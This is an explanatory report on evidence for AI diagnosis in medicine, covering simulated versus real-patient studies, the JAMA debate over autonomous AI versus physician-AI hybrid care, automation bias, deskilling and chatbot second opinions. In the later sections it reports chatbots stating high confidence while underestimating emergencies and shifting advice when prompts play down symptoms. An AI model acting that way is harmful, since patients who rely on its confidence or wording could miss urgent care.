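Stanford HAI reports that nearly half of clinical AI studies rely on simulated scenarios rather than real patient data. The other half do not necessarily test AI on real patients either. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, which found that nearly half used exam-style medical questions and only 5 per cent used real patient data. Handler was summarising a report on the state of clinical AI from a network of Stanford and Harvard researchers. One of its leaders was Brodeur, who has also shown an AI outperforming doctors.

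Critics say simulated cases leave out the hard part, because somebody has already decided which facts belong in the file and put them in medical language. Doctors call this step problem representation. It means turning a rambling story and a thick chart into a statement such as "sudden chest pain in a young man after a long flight". Once that is done, the diagnosis may be easier. Robert Wachter, a physician who has argued publicly with Emanuel about autonomous AI, writes in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that many doctors assumed until recently that problem representation would remain a distinctly human skill. He now expects AI to master it eventually.

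Microsoft's test partly addresses the objection, because MAI-DxO had to work out which facts to ask for, which an exam question doesn't require. But the gatekeeper answered every clear question truthfully and in clinical terms. The woman with the painful knee, who blamed her black stools on iron tablets and told nobody, would be a much easier patient in this test. If asked about her stools, the gatekeeper would describe them in words that point to bleeding, whereas the woman herself might say that everything was fine.

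The AI beat doctors who faced the same simulation, so the critics' objection that a clean file makes diagnosis easier holds only if it helped the AI more than the doctors. It probably did, because an LLM does all its work in text, while doctors are not used to typing questions to a program and cannot use what they would notice in the room. Nobody has measured how many of the 47 points come from this, but it seems unlikely to be all of them, because o1 also led on notes from real emergency visits.

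Simulation is a sensible place to start testing. Twenty doctors can attempt the same case, whereas a real patient usually gets one course of treatment. Researchers can also know the correct answer, and no patient is harmed when the AI is wrong. Cases taken from a journal carry a further risk, however, because an LLM may have been trained on them. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases, many of which were published after the models' training ended, to check whether MAI-DxO could handle cases it had never encountered.

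### When accuracy falls

Other experiments have made high-scoring models do much worse. In one that Handler describes, researchers rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the correct option became "none of the other answers", without changing the medicine. A test-taker who worked through the problem would still answer correctly by rejecting each listed disease, but one who relied on learned associations between diseases and descriptions would be drawn to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell sharply across leading AI systems, in some cases by more than a third. This suggests that exam scores partly reflect familiarity with the form of the question. It does not show that doctors are better, since people may also find such questions harder.

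Handler also reports studies in which models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions, work with missing information or revise a decision as new details emerged. On tests of reasoning under uncertainty, models performed more like medical students than experienced physicians, and they tended to commit firmly to an answer while the case was still ambiguous. That would be a serious fault in a second opinion, because patients have little to judge it by except how confident it sounds.

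All these studies date from 2025, and Handler acknowledges that newer models have replaced many of those they tested. At least one of the weaknesses has shrunk. MAI-DxO starts with only two or three sentences about a case and must ask for the rest, yet it solved more than four fifths of the cases. The Public's Radio describes earlier LLMs as struggling with uncertainty and with lists of possible diseases, and presents Brodeur's results as evidence of how much LLMs have improved. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, who was not involved in the study, called the model "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time".

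Less than three weeks earlier, a different Harvard group, Arya Rao and colleagues, had published more discouraging results from a study that scored current LLMs on five parts of clinical reasoning. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but did worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. According to M3 Global Research, Rao's team saw models settle on one diagnosis too early and concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own.

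The two Harvard results are compatible, because naming the disease a patient turned out to have is a different task from listing every dangerous disease she might have had. An LLM that says "heartburn" about a man with chest pain will usually be right, and a grader who checks only the final diagnosis will then mark it correct. An emergency doctor also wants a heart attack on the list, because missing one in even one such patient out of fifty would be a disaster. Results that cover only final diagnoses, including the main results for MAI-DxO, cannot show whether an LLM leaves out dangerous possibilities like this.

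Newer models can also fail to benefit from more information. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit*, researchers gave four models the first 24 hours of a patient's data and later the complete record. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 64.7 per cent of cases with the first day's data and in 59.2 per cent with the complete record. The other three models, including DeepSeek V3.1, also did worse with the complete record. These declines could all be due to chance, so the study does not prove that a fuller record does harm. But a doctor should do better with the record of a whole hospital stay than with only the first day's data, and none of the four models did. The LLMs tested on Shanghai pregnancy records had similar trouble picking out what mattered from a long history.

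AI's accuracy may also depend on the patient's language. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* compared the same written cases in English and Polish. GPT-5 correctly judged how urgently the patient needed care in 93.1 per cent of the English cases and 86.7 per cent of the Polish ones. For Llama 3.3, an older model, the figures were 93.1 and 75.9 per cent. This study was also too small to rule out chance, though both models did worse in Polish on every measure it reports as a percentage.

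The models in these experiments are all older than the best ones available at the end of 2026, which may do better. The weaknesses appeared only when researchers altered the questions or graded a different part of the reasoning, so higher scores on the original tests will not show whether newer models still have them.

### Better at what, and than whom

The strongest evidence is that the best AI systems, given a written description of a difficult case, correctly name the disease more often than a generalist working alone, even when the generalist can look things up. There is also fairly good evidence that an LLM can match or beat individual doctors at diagnosing emergency patients from the notes made in the first hours. This supports Kennedy's argument better than the length of the record does, because a patient who takes her records to a chatbot for a second opinion is asking it to do much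 the same thing.

Some other tasks look promising for AI. Handler cites a study in which a model analysed continuous readings from wearable sensors and predicted hospital patients' deterioration 8 to 24 hours earlier than standard alerts. The study compared the model with an alarm system rather than with doctors, though no doctor could watch that many readings all night. In simulated primary care consultations where nobody was ill, another AI was rated at least as highly as physicians on qualities such as honesty and empathy, where the six physician groups might have expected doctors to be strongest.

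None of these comparisons shows that AI is better than a specialist in the specialist's field, or than a team of doctors who can confer. They also provide little evidence about choosing the right treatment for a patient with three other diseases, or about deciding that a worried patient needs no tests.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether AI diagnosis improves patients' health. A correct diagnosis often doesn't change the outcome, because the treatment would have been the same or the patient would have recovered anyway. An AI that finds more disease may also cause harm through extra scans, biopsies and worry. To find out whether the benefits outweigh the harms, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to care with AI diagnosis or to usual care, then compare deaths, complications and missed illnesses. Such trials are rare even for products already on sale. Stanford HAI reports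 that among FDA-authorised AI medical devices with clinical studies behind them, only 2.4 per cent had support from randomised trials.

Microsoft plans to move from simulated cases to testing MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel, but it has given no start date. EconoTimes reports that patients will interact with MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate them independently, and researchers will compare the two assessments. The study would test the AI with people who forget, misunderstand and leave things out, which its cases so far have not done. It would measure whether MAI-DxO reaches the right diagnosis, but finding out whether patients end up healthier would require a further trial in which the AI's answer affects their care.

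## Whether AI works better with a physician or alone

The six physician groups want doctors to use AI and keep the final decision, an arrangement called hybrid care. Six weeks before Kennedy spoke, an essay in the AMA's journal, *JAMA*, argued that hybrid care may soon be worse for patients than AI alone. Studies comparing AI with doctors cannot settle the question, because most of them test the two separately.

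### The argument in *JAMA*

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* has four authors: Emanuel, Vinod Khosla, Khosla's son Neal, and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania. It came out in mid-August 2026, though Littrell dates it to September. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) gives the date as 17 August, which fits Owens's statement that *JAMA* published it on a Monday. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives 14 August. The essay is an opinion piece about other people's experiments, and The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* criticizes *JAMA*'s press release for calling it a "peer-reviewed study".

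The authors claim that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, letting people overrule it makes the results worse. They expect doctors who rely on AI to lose skill while AI keeps improving. They therefore conclude that AI alone will probably beat both unaided doctors and hybrid care at these tasks, and that it will be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. They exempt surgery, childbirth and other physical work, which robots cannot yet do alone.

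Two of the authors stand to gain if regulators agree with them. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, an online primary care company that Neal Khosla runs. Emanuel is a partner at a venture firm that invests in healthcare, according to The Medical Republic. Vinod Khosla disclosed the Curai investment again in a later essay, Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, where he said doctors at the company supervise AI assistants, so for now he also profits from hybrid care. The oncologist Vinay Prasad responded to critics of these interests by saying that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. That is a poor defence of the practice, but the authors cite the studies they rely on, so readers can check whether those studies support their argument.

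### The five tasks

The claim that AI outperforms physicians has the best support in diagnosis. Besides Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the authors cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct disease first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of those cases.

The evidence cited on gathering information comes from AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. In 159 simulated consultations, expert physicians rated AMIE's questions about the patient's main complaint favourably 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the doctors. AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for primary care physicians. However, appropriateness was judged largely by agreement with guidelines, and a guideline for one disease is of limited help in treating an 80-year-old who has four. The Conversation's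 *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options.

In a randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while those under ordinary care took more than 56. But the trial had only 16 patients in each group, and the AI applied dosing rules that a clinician had chosen. The AI was faster mainly because it could check on patients every day.

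John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, attacked this evidence in *Wired*. IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, reports his complaint that some of the cited studies are only simulations, not the blinded trials that medicine treats as its gold standard, and that some contradict the authors. Emanuel answered that he and his colleagues were predicting the situation in four years, when AI will be much more advanced. That is a fair answer to criticism of older models, but it does not address Whyte's complaint about simulations, since better models will not make a simulated patient behave like a real one.

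The authors themselves acknowledge that most of the evidence is simulated, and that doctors matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, for instance at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder. In an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026), Emanuel blamed the lack of real-world studies on missing rules for liability, regulation and payment. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote on X that AI's superiority in real medicine "remains unproven".

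They are less even-handed about old models. They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But epocrates points out that GPT-4, the model used in the best-known experiment on hybrid care, is also out of date.

Sumant Ranji raises a further objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply from the University of California, San Francisco. Ranji describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an LLM advised clinicians. Their records of diagnoses and treatment plans improved, but treatment failed about as often as before. The trial tested hybrid care, so it counts as much against the AMA's hopes as against Emanuel's.

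In a different reply, posted on LinkedIn and quoted by The Medical Republic, Whyte allowed that Emanuel might be right about the tasks but objected that medicine is more than a set of tasks. Wachter had earlier compared doctors with hotel doormen. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door later finds out that he also hailed taxis and kept an eye on strangers. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered, in a response that Wachter published, that keeping a doorman doesn't cause deaths, whereas American doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. Prasad adds that patients will always need comfort, but that a nurse with a good bedside manner might comfort them better than an oncologist.

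### The arithmetic of overruling

The second premise seems counterintuitive because a second reviewer is supposed to catch mistakes. Emanuel explained it to Southwick with a hypothetical AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A doctor correcting it would have very few errors to find and many right answers that they could wrongly change.

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a doctor reviews them all. If she wrongly rejects 5 per cent of its right answers, she adds 45 errors, so she must correct 45 of the AI's 100 wrong answers to match its accuracy alone. If the AI is right in 990 cases and she rejects right answers at the same rate, she adds about 50 errors and has only 10 to correct, so the two together are less accurate than the AI alone even if she corrects all 10.

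Suppose a doctor reviews an AI's answers. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. Her review raises accuracy only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, she must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

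So Emanuel is right about the direction if the doctor's habits stay the same as the AI improves. But the calculation gives every mistake equal weight. A doctor who changes fifty correct choices of skin cream to harmless wrong ones and prevents ten deaths lowers accuracy but does a great deal of good.

What the doctor knows also matters. A doctor who has heard that the woman with the painful knee has black stools can rightly overrule a chatbot that lacks this fact and recommends naproxen, even if the doctor is no cleverer than the chatbot. Written test cases, however, usually give both the same facts.

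### Experiments on hybrid care

Doctors using AI usually do better than doctors working alone, though sometimes only slightly. They seldom do better than AI alone when the AI outperforms the doctor.

The reply's main source is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding AI improved people's results when people were the stronger side, but adding a person made the AI's results worse when AI was stronger. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone.

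The clearest medical example is a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians worked through written cases based on real patients. Half of the physicians had GPT-4, and the other half had only their usual references. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent when it worked through the cases alone.

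Some of that 16-point gap probably comes from doctors rejecting good advice, but not necessarily all of it. The researchers wrote the instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the physicians wrote their own without training. Some doctors may have asked poor questions and never received good advice to reject.

The same group's next trial, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, tested management decisions, such as what to do about a mass found unexpectedly in a patient's lung. Physicians who used GPT-4 scored about six and a half points higher than those who did not, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Adding a physician did no measurable harm in this trial, so the loss seen in the first trial does not always occur.

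Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely most on a study of 461 real online visits at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system. An AI questioned each patient by chat and drafted recommendations, which the physician could see before making her own. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that expert reviewers judged 77.1 per cent of the AI's recommendations optimal, against 67.1 per cent of the physicians'. The study answers two of the usual objections, because the patients were real and the AI collected its own facts. But Zeltzer and colleagues, who ran the study, could not tell whether the physicians had looked at the AI's advice, and the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI did well in that clinic, but much weaker evidence that physicians made its recommendations worse.

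Whyte's counterexample was a study published in February in which most people failed to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that its participants were relaying somebody else's scripted symptoms, so they could describe "the worst headache" of a patient's life to the AI as "a bad headache". The objection is reasonable, although real patients also play down their symptoms.

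One of the best replies to the *JAMA* essay is a reader's comment on Prasad's. The commenter argues that in a study built on prepared cases, an expert has already checked the facts, so the doctor has nothing to correct. In a clinic, the doctor may be the only one trying to establish the facts. The arithmetic supports this, because prepared cases lower *c*, the share of errors a doctor can fix, without reducing her chances to change right answers to wrong ones. The trials so far therefore probably understate what a doctor adds, though nobody knows by how much.

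### Too much trust and too little

Doctors who review AI output can err through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject it even when it is right.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Their drop in accuracy was only about two fifths smaller, and they still went against a correct suggestion nearly one time in five.

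With those rates, the inequality above implies that a very experienced radiologist would improve on an AI only if the AI was right less than about 72 per cent of the time, and an inexperienced one only if it was right less than about half the time. These figures are rough, because doctors may learn to defer more to an AI that has proved reliable.

But even justified trust in AI makes a doctor less watchful. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter relays Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello's worry about a doctor whose AI has been right the last 20 times and then goes badly wrong. Workload adds to the problem. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports an argument by a scholar named Price that rushed clinicians, especially in poorly funded hospitals, have little room for careful oversight.

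The *JAMA* paper stresses aversion to AI rather than bias. It reports that about 75 per cent of studies on the subject find aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Among doctors, it may be becoming less common. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which hospital internists adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from AI or from a human specialist. If this result holds elsewhere, doctors will overrule fewer of AI's correct answers, which weakens the case against hybrid care. But they may also catch fewer of its errors, and a doctor who accepts every answer delays care without improving it.

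### Loss of skill

The evidence for deskilling, in which people lose a skill after coming to rely on a machine for it, comes mainly from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

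A six-point fall would matter to patients if AI caused it, but the study can't show that it did, because nobody assigned doctors or patients at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the centres were doing many more colonoscopies by the end, so tired or hurried doctors could account for some of the drop. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so it's unclear whether trainees would lose more of the skill or never acquire it. Spotting a growth on a moving image is a visual skill, which may fade faster or slower than the ability to reason about a diagnosis.

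Some LLM users have noticed the danger in themselves. Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025) excerpts an account of a man who left the hospital one day and realised he had not thought independently about a single patient. He now makes himself settle on a diagnosis before consulting AI. According to Tradeoffs' *Should I Trust AI to Diagnose Me?* (2025), the physician and writer Dhruv Khullar does much the same, then uses AI to check whether he has missed anything.

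Deskilling supports the *JAMA* argument less than it first appears to. It would make doctors worse at reviewing AI's work, which counts against hybrid care. But doctors would lose their skills faster if AI did all the work, and Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will still need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down. The argument's conclusion also doesn't depend on deskilling, because if AI improves enough, it will overtake even doctors who have kept all their skills.

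### The comparison with chess

The paper offers chess as a precedent. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. An unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 AI alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers.

In chess, teams of humans and computers remained the strongest players for years after Kasparov's defeat, but computers alone eventually overtook them. This suggests that physicians working with AI could outperform AI alone for a long time, though not always. But AI is improving much faster now, so that period could be short in medicine.

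In other respects chess is a poor model of medicine. Both players see the whole position, but a patient may forget to mention something relevant. A program can play itself millions of times and learn within minutes whether it won, while a doctor may wait years to find out whether a treatment worked, or never find out. Chess also has only one aim, which is to win. Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably want different treatments, one to live as long as possible and the other to avoid another month in hospital. The analogy fits best where medicine comes closest to complete information and a quick, clear result, as in adjusting a dose based on daily blood sugar readings.

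### Ways of dividing the work

In hybrid care, the doctor can see the AI's opinion first or give her own before seeing it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared the two arrangements in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. In both, the clinician and the AI assessed the case independently, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI went first, 82 per cent when they went first, and 75 per cent when they used ordinary references instead. AI alone scored 90 per cent. The trial was too small to show whether the two arrangements differed from each other or from AI alone.

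For most diagnostic work at present, it is therefore better for the doctor to make her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This approach loses little or no measurable accuracy, maintains her diagnostic skills, and lets her check the AI's suggestion against her own judgment in case it is wrong. But it takes her time with every patient, which is a real objection in a clinic already short of doctors.

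Good evidence from screening programmes supports another arrangement, in which AI sorts the cases and doctors concentrate on the doubtful ones. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025, enrolled more than 100,000 women and used AI to score the breast X-rays of about half of them. In that group, one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the rest, whereas two normally read every image. Radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. Even the *JAMA* article makes an exception for radiology, arguing that AI and doctors work best together there because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

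The case for AI working alone is strongest in narrow, routine tasks where its error rate is known. Although *Beyond autonomy* (2026) argues for AI as a teammate, it reports 99.9 per cent sensitivity for ChestLink, a product that screens chest X-rays, which means it would miss about one in a thousand abnormal images. A doctor who rechecked every image it cleared would find very few errors and would soon stop looking carefully. The insulin trial, in which a clinician chose the rules and a machine applied them every day, supports the same conclusion.

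Having AI draft everything and a busy physician approve it has the least support of any arrangement, though many doctors prefer it. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99 per cent of physicians said they should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. They may have good reasons for wanting that authority, but the experiments suggest that quick approval does little to catch a bad AI's errors and can make a very good AI's recommendations worse.

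## What a second opinion from AI gives a patient

Kennedy called AI's advice a second opinion. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* defines a second opinion as a re-evaluation of a doctor's diagnosis or treatment by a second, independent doctor from the same field. A chatbot isn't a doctor, so its advice doesn't meet that definition, but it might still serve the same purpose for the patient.

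To give a useful second opinion, an assessor has to reach a view independently, because anyone who starts from the first doctor's conclusion may repeat the same mistake. The assessor also needs at least the facts the first doctor had. If the two opinions differ, the patient needs a way to find out which is right, such as a biopsy or a visit to a specialist.

Second opinions from doctors often change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Studies across many specialties have found a new diagnosis in 2 to 60 per cent of patients and a change of treatment in 20 to 60 per cent. In general internal medicine, about 10 per cent of patients get a new diagnosis. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a systematic review, reports that the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50 to 57 per cent of cases and changed it in 13 to 15 per cent. Treatment advice can change more often than the diagnosis.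 Among lung cancer patients in one of the reviewed studies, the two opinions differed on the diagnosis in 9 per cent of cases and on treatment in 37 per cent.

These rates don't show how often first doctors are wrong. Patients mostly ask for a second opinion when the first doctor can't explain their symptoms or the treatment isn't working, so their cases are harder than average. The second doctor may also be the one who is mistaken.

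### How many people ask AI

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 34 per cent said they consult chatbots about their health (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 22 per cent use them to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, which is the use closest to what Kennedy described. Fifteen per cent ask a chatbot to help them decide whether to see a doctor at all, so they get the AI's opinion before a doctor's.

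For some people, the AI's opinion is also the last one they get. In an early 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 58 per cent of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. About one in five users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI, and nearly as many had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

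Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that 29 per cent of adults now ask chatbots about health at least monthly, up from 17 per cent in a 2024 KFF poll. *Physicians' evolving relationship with AI in 5 notes*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, describes a January 2026 survey in which about 51 per cent of adults said they had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. That figure is hard to believe, because only about a third of adults in the Pew and KFF polls asked AI about health for any reason.

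### When the prompt contains the diagnosis

A patient who wants a second opinion often types something like "my doctor says this is migraine, is that right?" This question gives the AI the diagnosis it is supposed to check. An LLM generates its answer from everything in the prompt, so the word "migraine" can influence the answer even when the symptoms fit another diagnosis better.

There is good evidence that a similar kind of remark has a large effect. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how urgently it told patients to seek care, in a study announced in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. Prompts that played down the patient's symptoms shifted the advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk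 emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). For example, if ChatGPT Health otherwise gave the less urgent advice one time in twenty, it would give it nearly two times in five when the symptoms were played down.

The researchers did not test prompts that included a doctor's diagnosis, but one could easily influence the chatbot as much as a reassuring remark does. Patients also supply their own diagnoses. If the woman with the painful knee types that her iron tablets have turned her stools black, she has already explained away the symptom the chatbot should flag.

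A patient can reduce this problem by describing the symptoms, test results and medicines first, and revealing the doctor's diagnosis only after the AI has listed possibilities. Even then, the AI's opinion isn't fully independent. An uploaded record contains the first doctor's interpretation, including any mistaken code that later notes have repeated. The AI was also trained on much the same medical literature as the doctor, so both may miss the same things. A second doctor's opinion has these weaknesses too, to some extent, because that doctor studied much the same literature and often starts with the first doctor's letter.

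### What the AI knew and what the user got

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports the largest randomised study of the question. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to act out, and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

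When the researchers gave the LLMs the full scenarios directly, the LLMs named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, less often than the group without an assigned LLM. The LLMs alone chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent, which was no better than that group.

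In the transcripts, the LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. The LLMs also gave inconsistent advice. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and the AI told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

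Users lost even more correct answers afterwards, when the LLM had suggested the right condition but they left it out of their final answer. The LLMs suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

This appears to be the February study that John Whyte of the AMA cited against the *JAMA* essay. Emanuel's objection that participants were relaying someone else's symptoms applies mainly to the first loss. A person with a real headache might describe it better than someone working from a script, but would still have to choose among the AI's suggestions. The age of the models is a more serious limitation, because Bean's team collected the data in autumn 2024 and today's LLMs are much stronger.

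Better models will help most if they get better at interviewing. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the diagnosis that was eventually accepted. Doctors learn to draw that history out, while a chatbot's user often has to guess which details matter. The patient's wording can also lead to errors. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested 12 fairly small open models and found that they lost accuracy when patients described an illness in their own way.

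A Google study suggests that much of this is fixable. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 802 adults use a chatbot before medical appointments. All the chatbots ran on the same LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but some versions were told to gather the patient's history, explain what to expect and draw up questions for the doctor. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were grading judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2 per cent of conversations with these versions, compared with 50.6 per cent with the plain one. Patients who used these versions were also more likely to feel prepared (73.8 per cent, compared with 57.0 per cent).

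Instructions alone produced that substantial improvement. But Google tested its own product, every participant had a chatbot, and the researchers did not measure anyone's health afterwards. Clinicians' and patients' ratings were also not significantly correlated, so how well prepared patients felt was a poor indicator of how good the help was.

Patients' difficulty in choosing between opinions may be harder to fix. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians found clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated them all about equally well. The AI's stated confidence doesn't help patients choose much better. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6 per cent of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

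People can also be slow to accept good advice. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomised trial in which laypeople chose a level of care, consulted either ChatGPT or a symptom-checking app called Ada, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent with Ada but stayed at about 54 per cent with ChatGPT. Even with Ada, people who first chose wrongly and then received correct advice switched to the right answer only 37 per cent of the time.

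### Whether chatbots recognise emergencies

In triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, underestimating the urgency is much more dangerous than overestimating it. In Ramaswamy's test, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of emergencies. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* quotes Ramaswamy as saying that it did well on "textbook emergencies such as stroke" but struggled where the danger was less obvious. It also sent roughly 65 per cent of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026). In one case it described the signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation but still gave the wrong advice.

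The 52 per cent figure is less reliable than it sounds. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that it comes from four written cases, each presented in 16 variations. The cases cover only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and a physician who reviewed the answers for the new study didn't agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

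Fraile Navarro's team gave the original cases to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team varied the wording of each case and the form of the answer. The results for the four emergencies changed greatly.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Original test wording | A letter from A to D, with an explanation | 17% |
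| Original test wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | A single letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The last row is closest to ordinary use and looks the worst, but every free-text answer counted as an error in the rewritten cases still told the patient to see a doctor the same day. For suspected ketoacidosis, a typical answer told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Across all 60 cases, about 60 per cent of the free-text answers depended on something the patient had to check or report.

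This is reasonable advice, and the reviewing physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. But it relies on the patient to take the reading, understand it and act, and Bean's participants often failed to use correct information they had been given. Neither study shows how often a frightened person at home would end up in the right place. The newer test also used the underlying models rather than ChatGPT Health, and it ended after one message, so the models' questions went unanswered.

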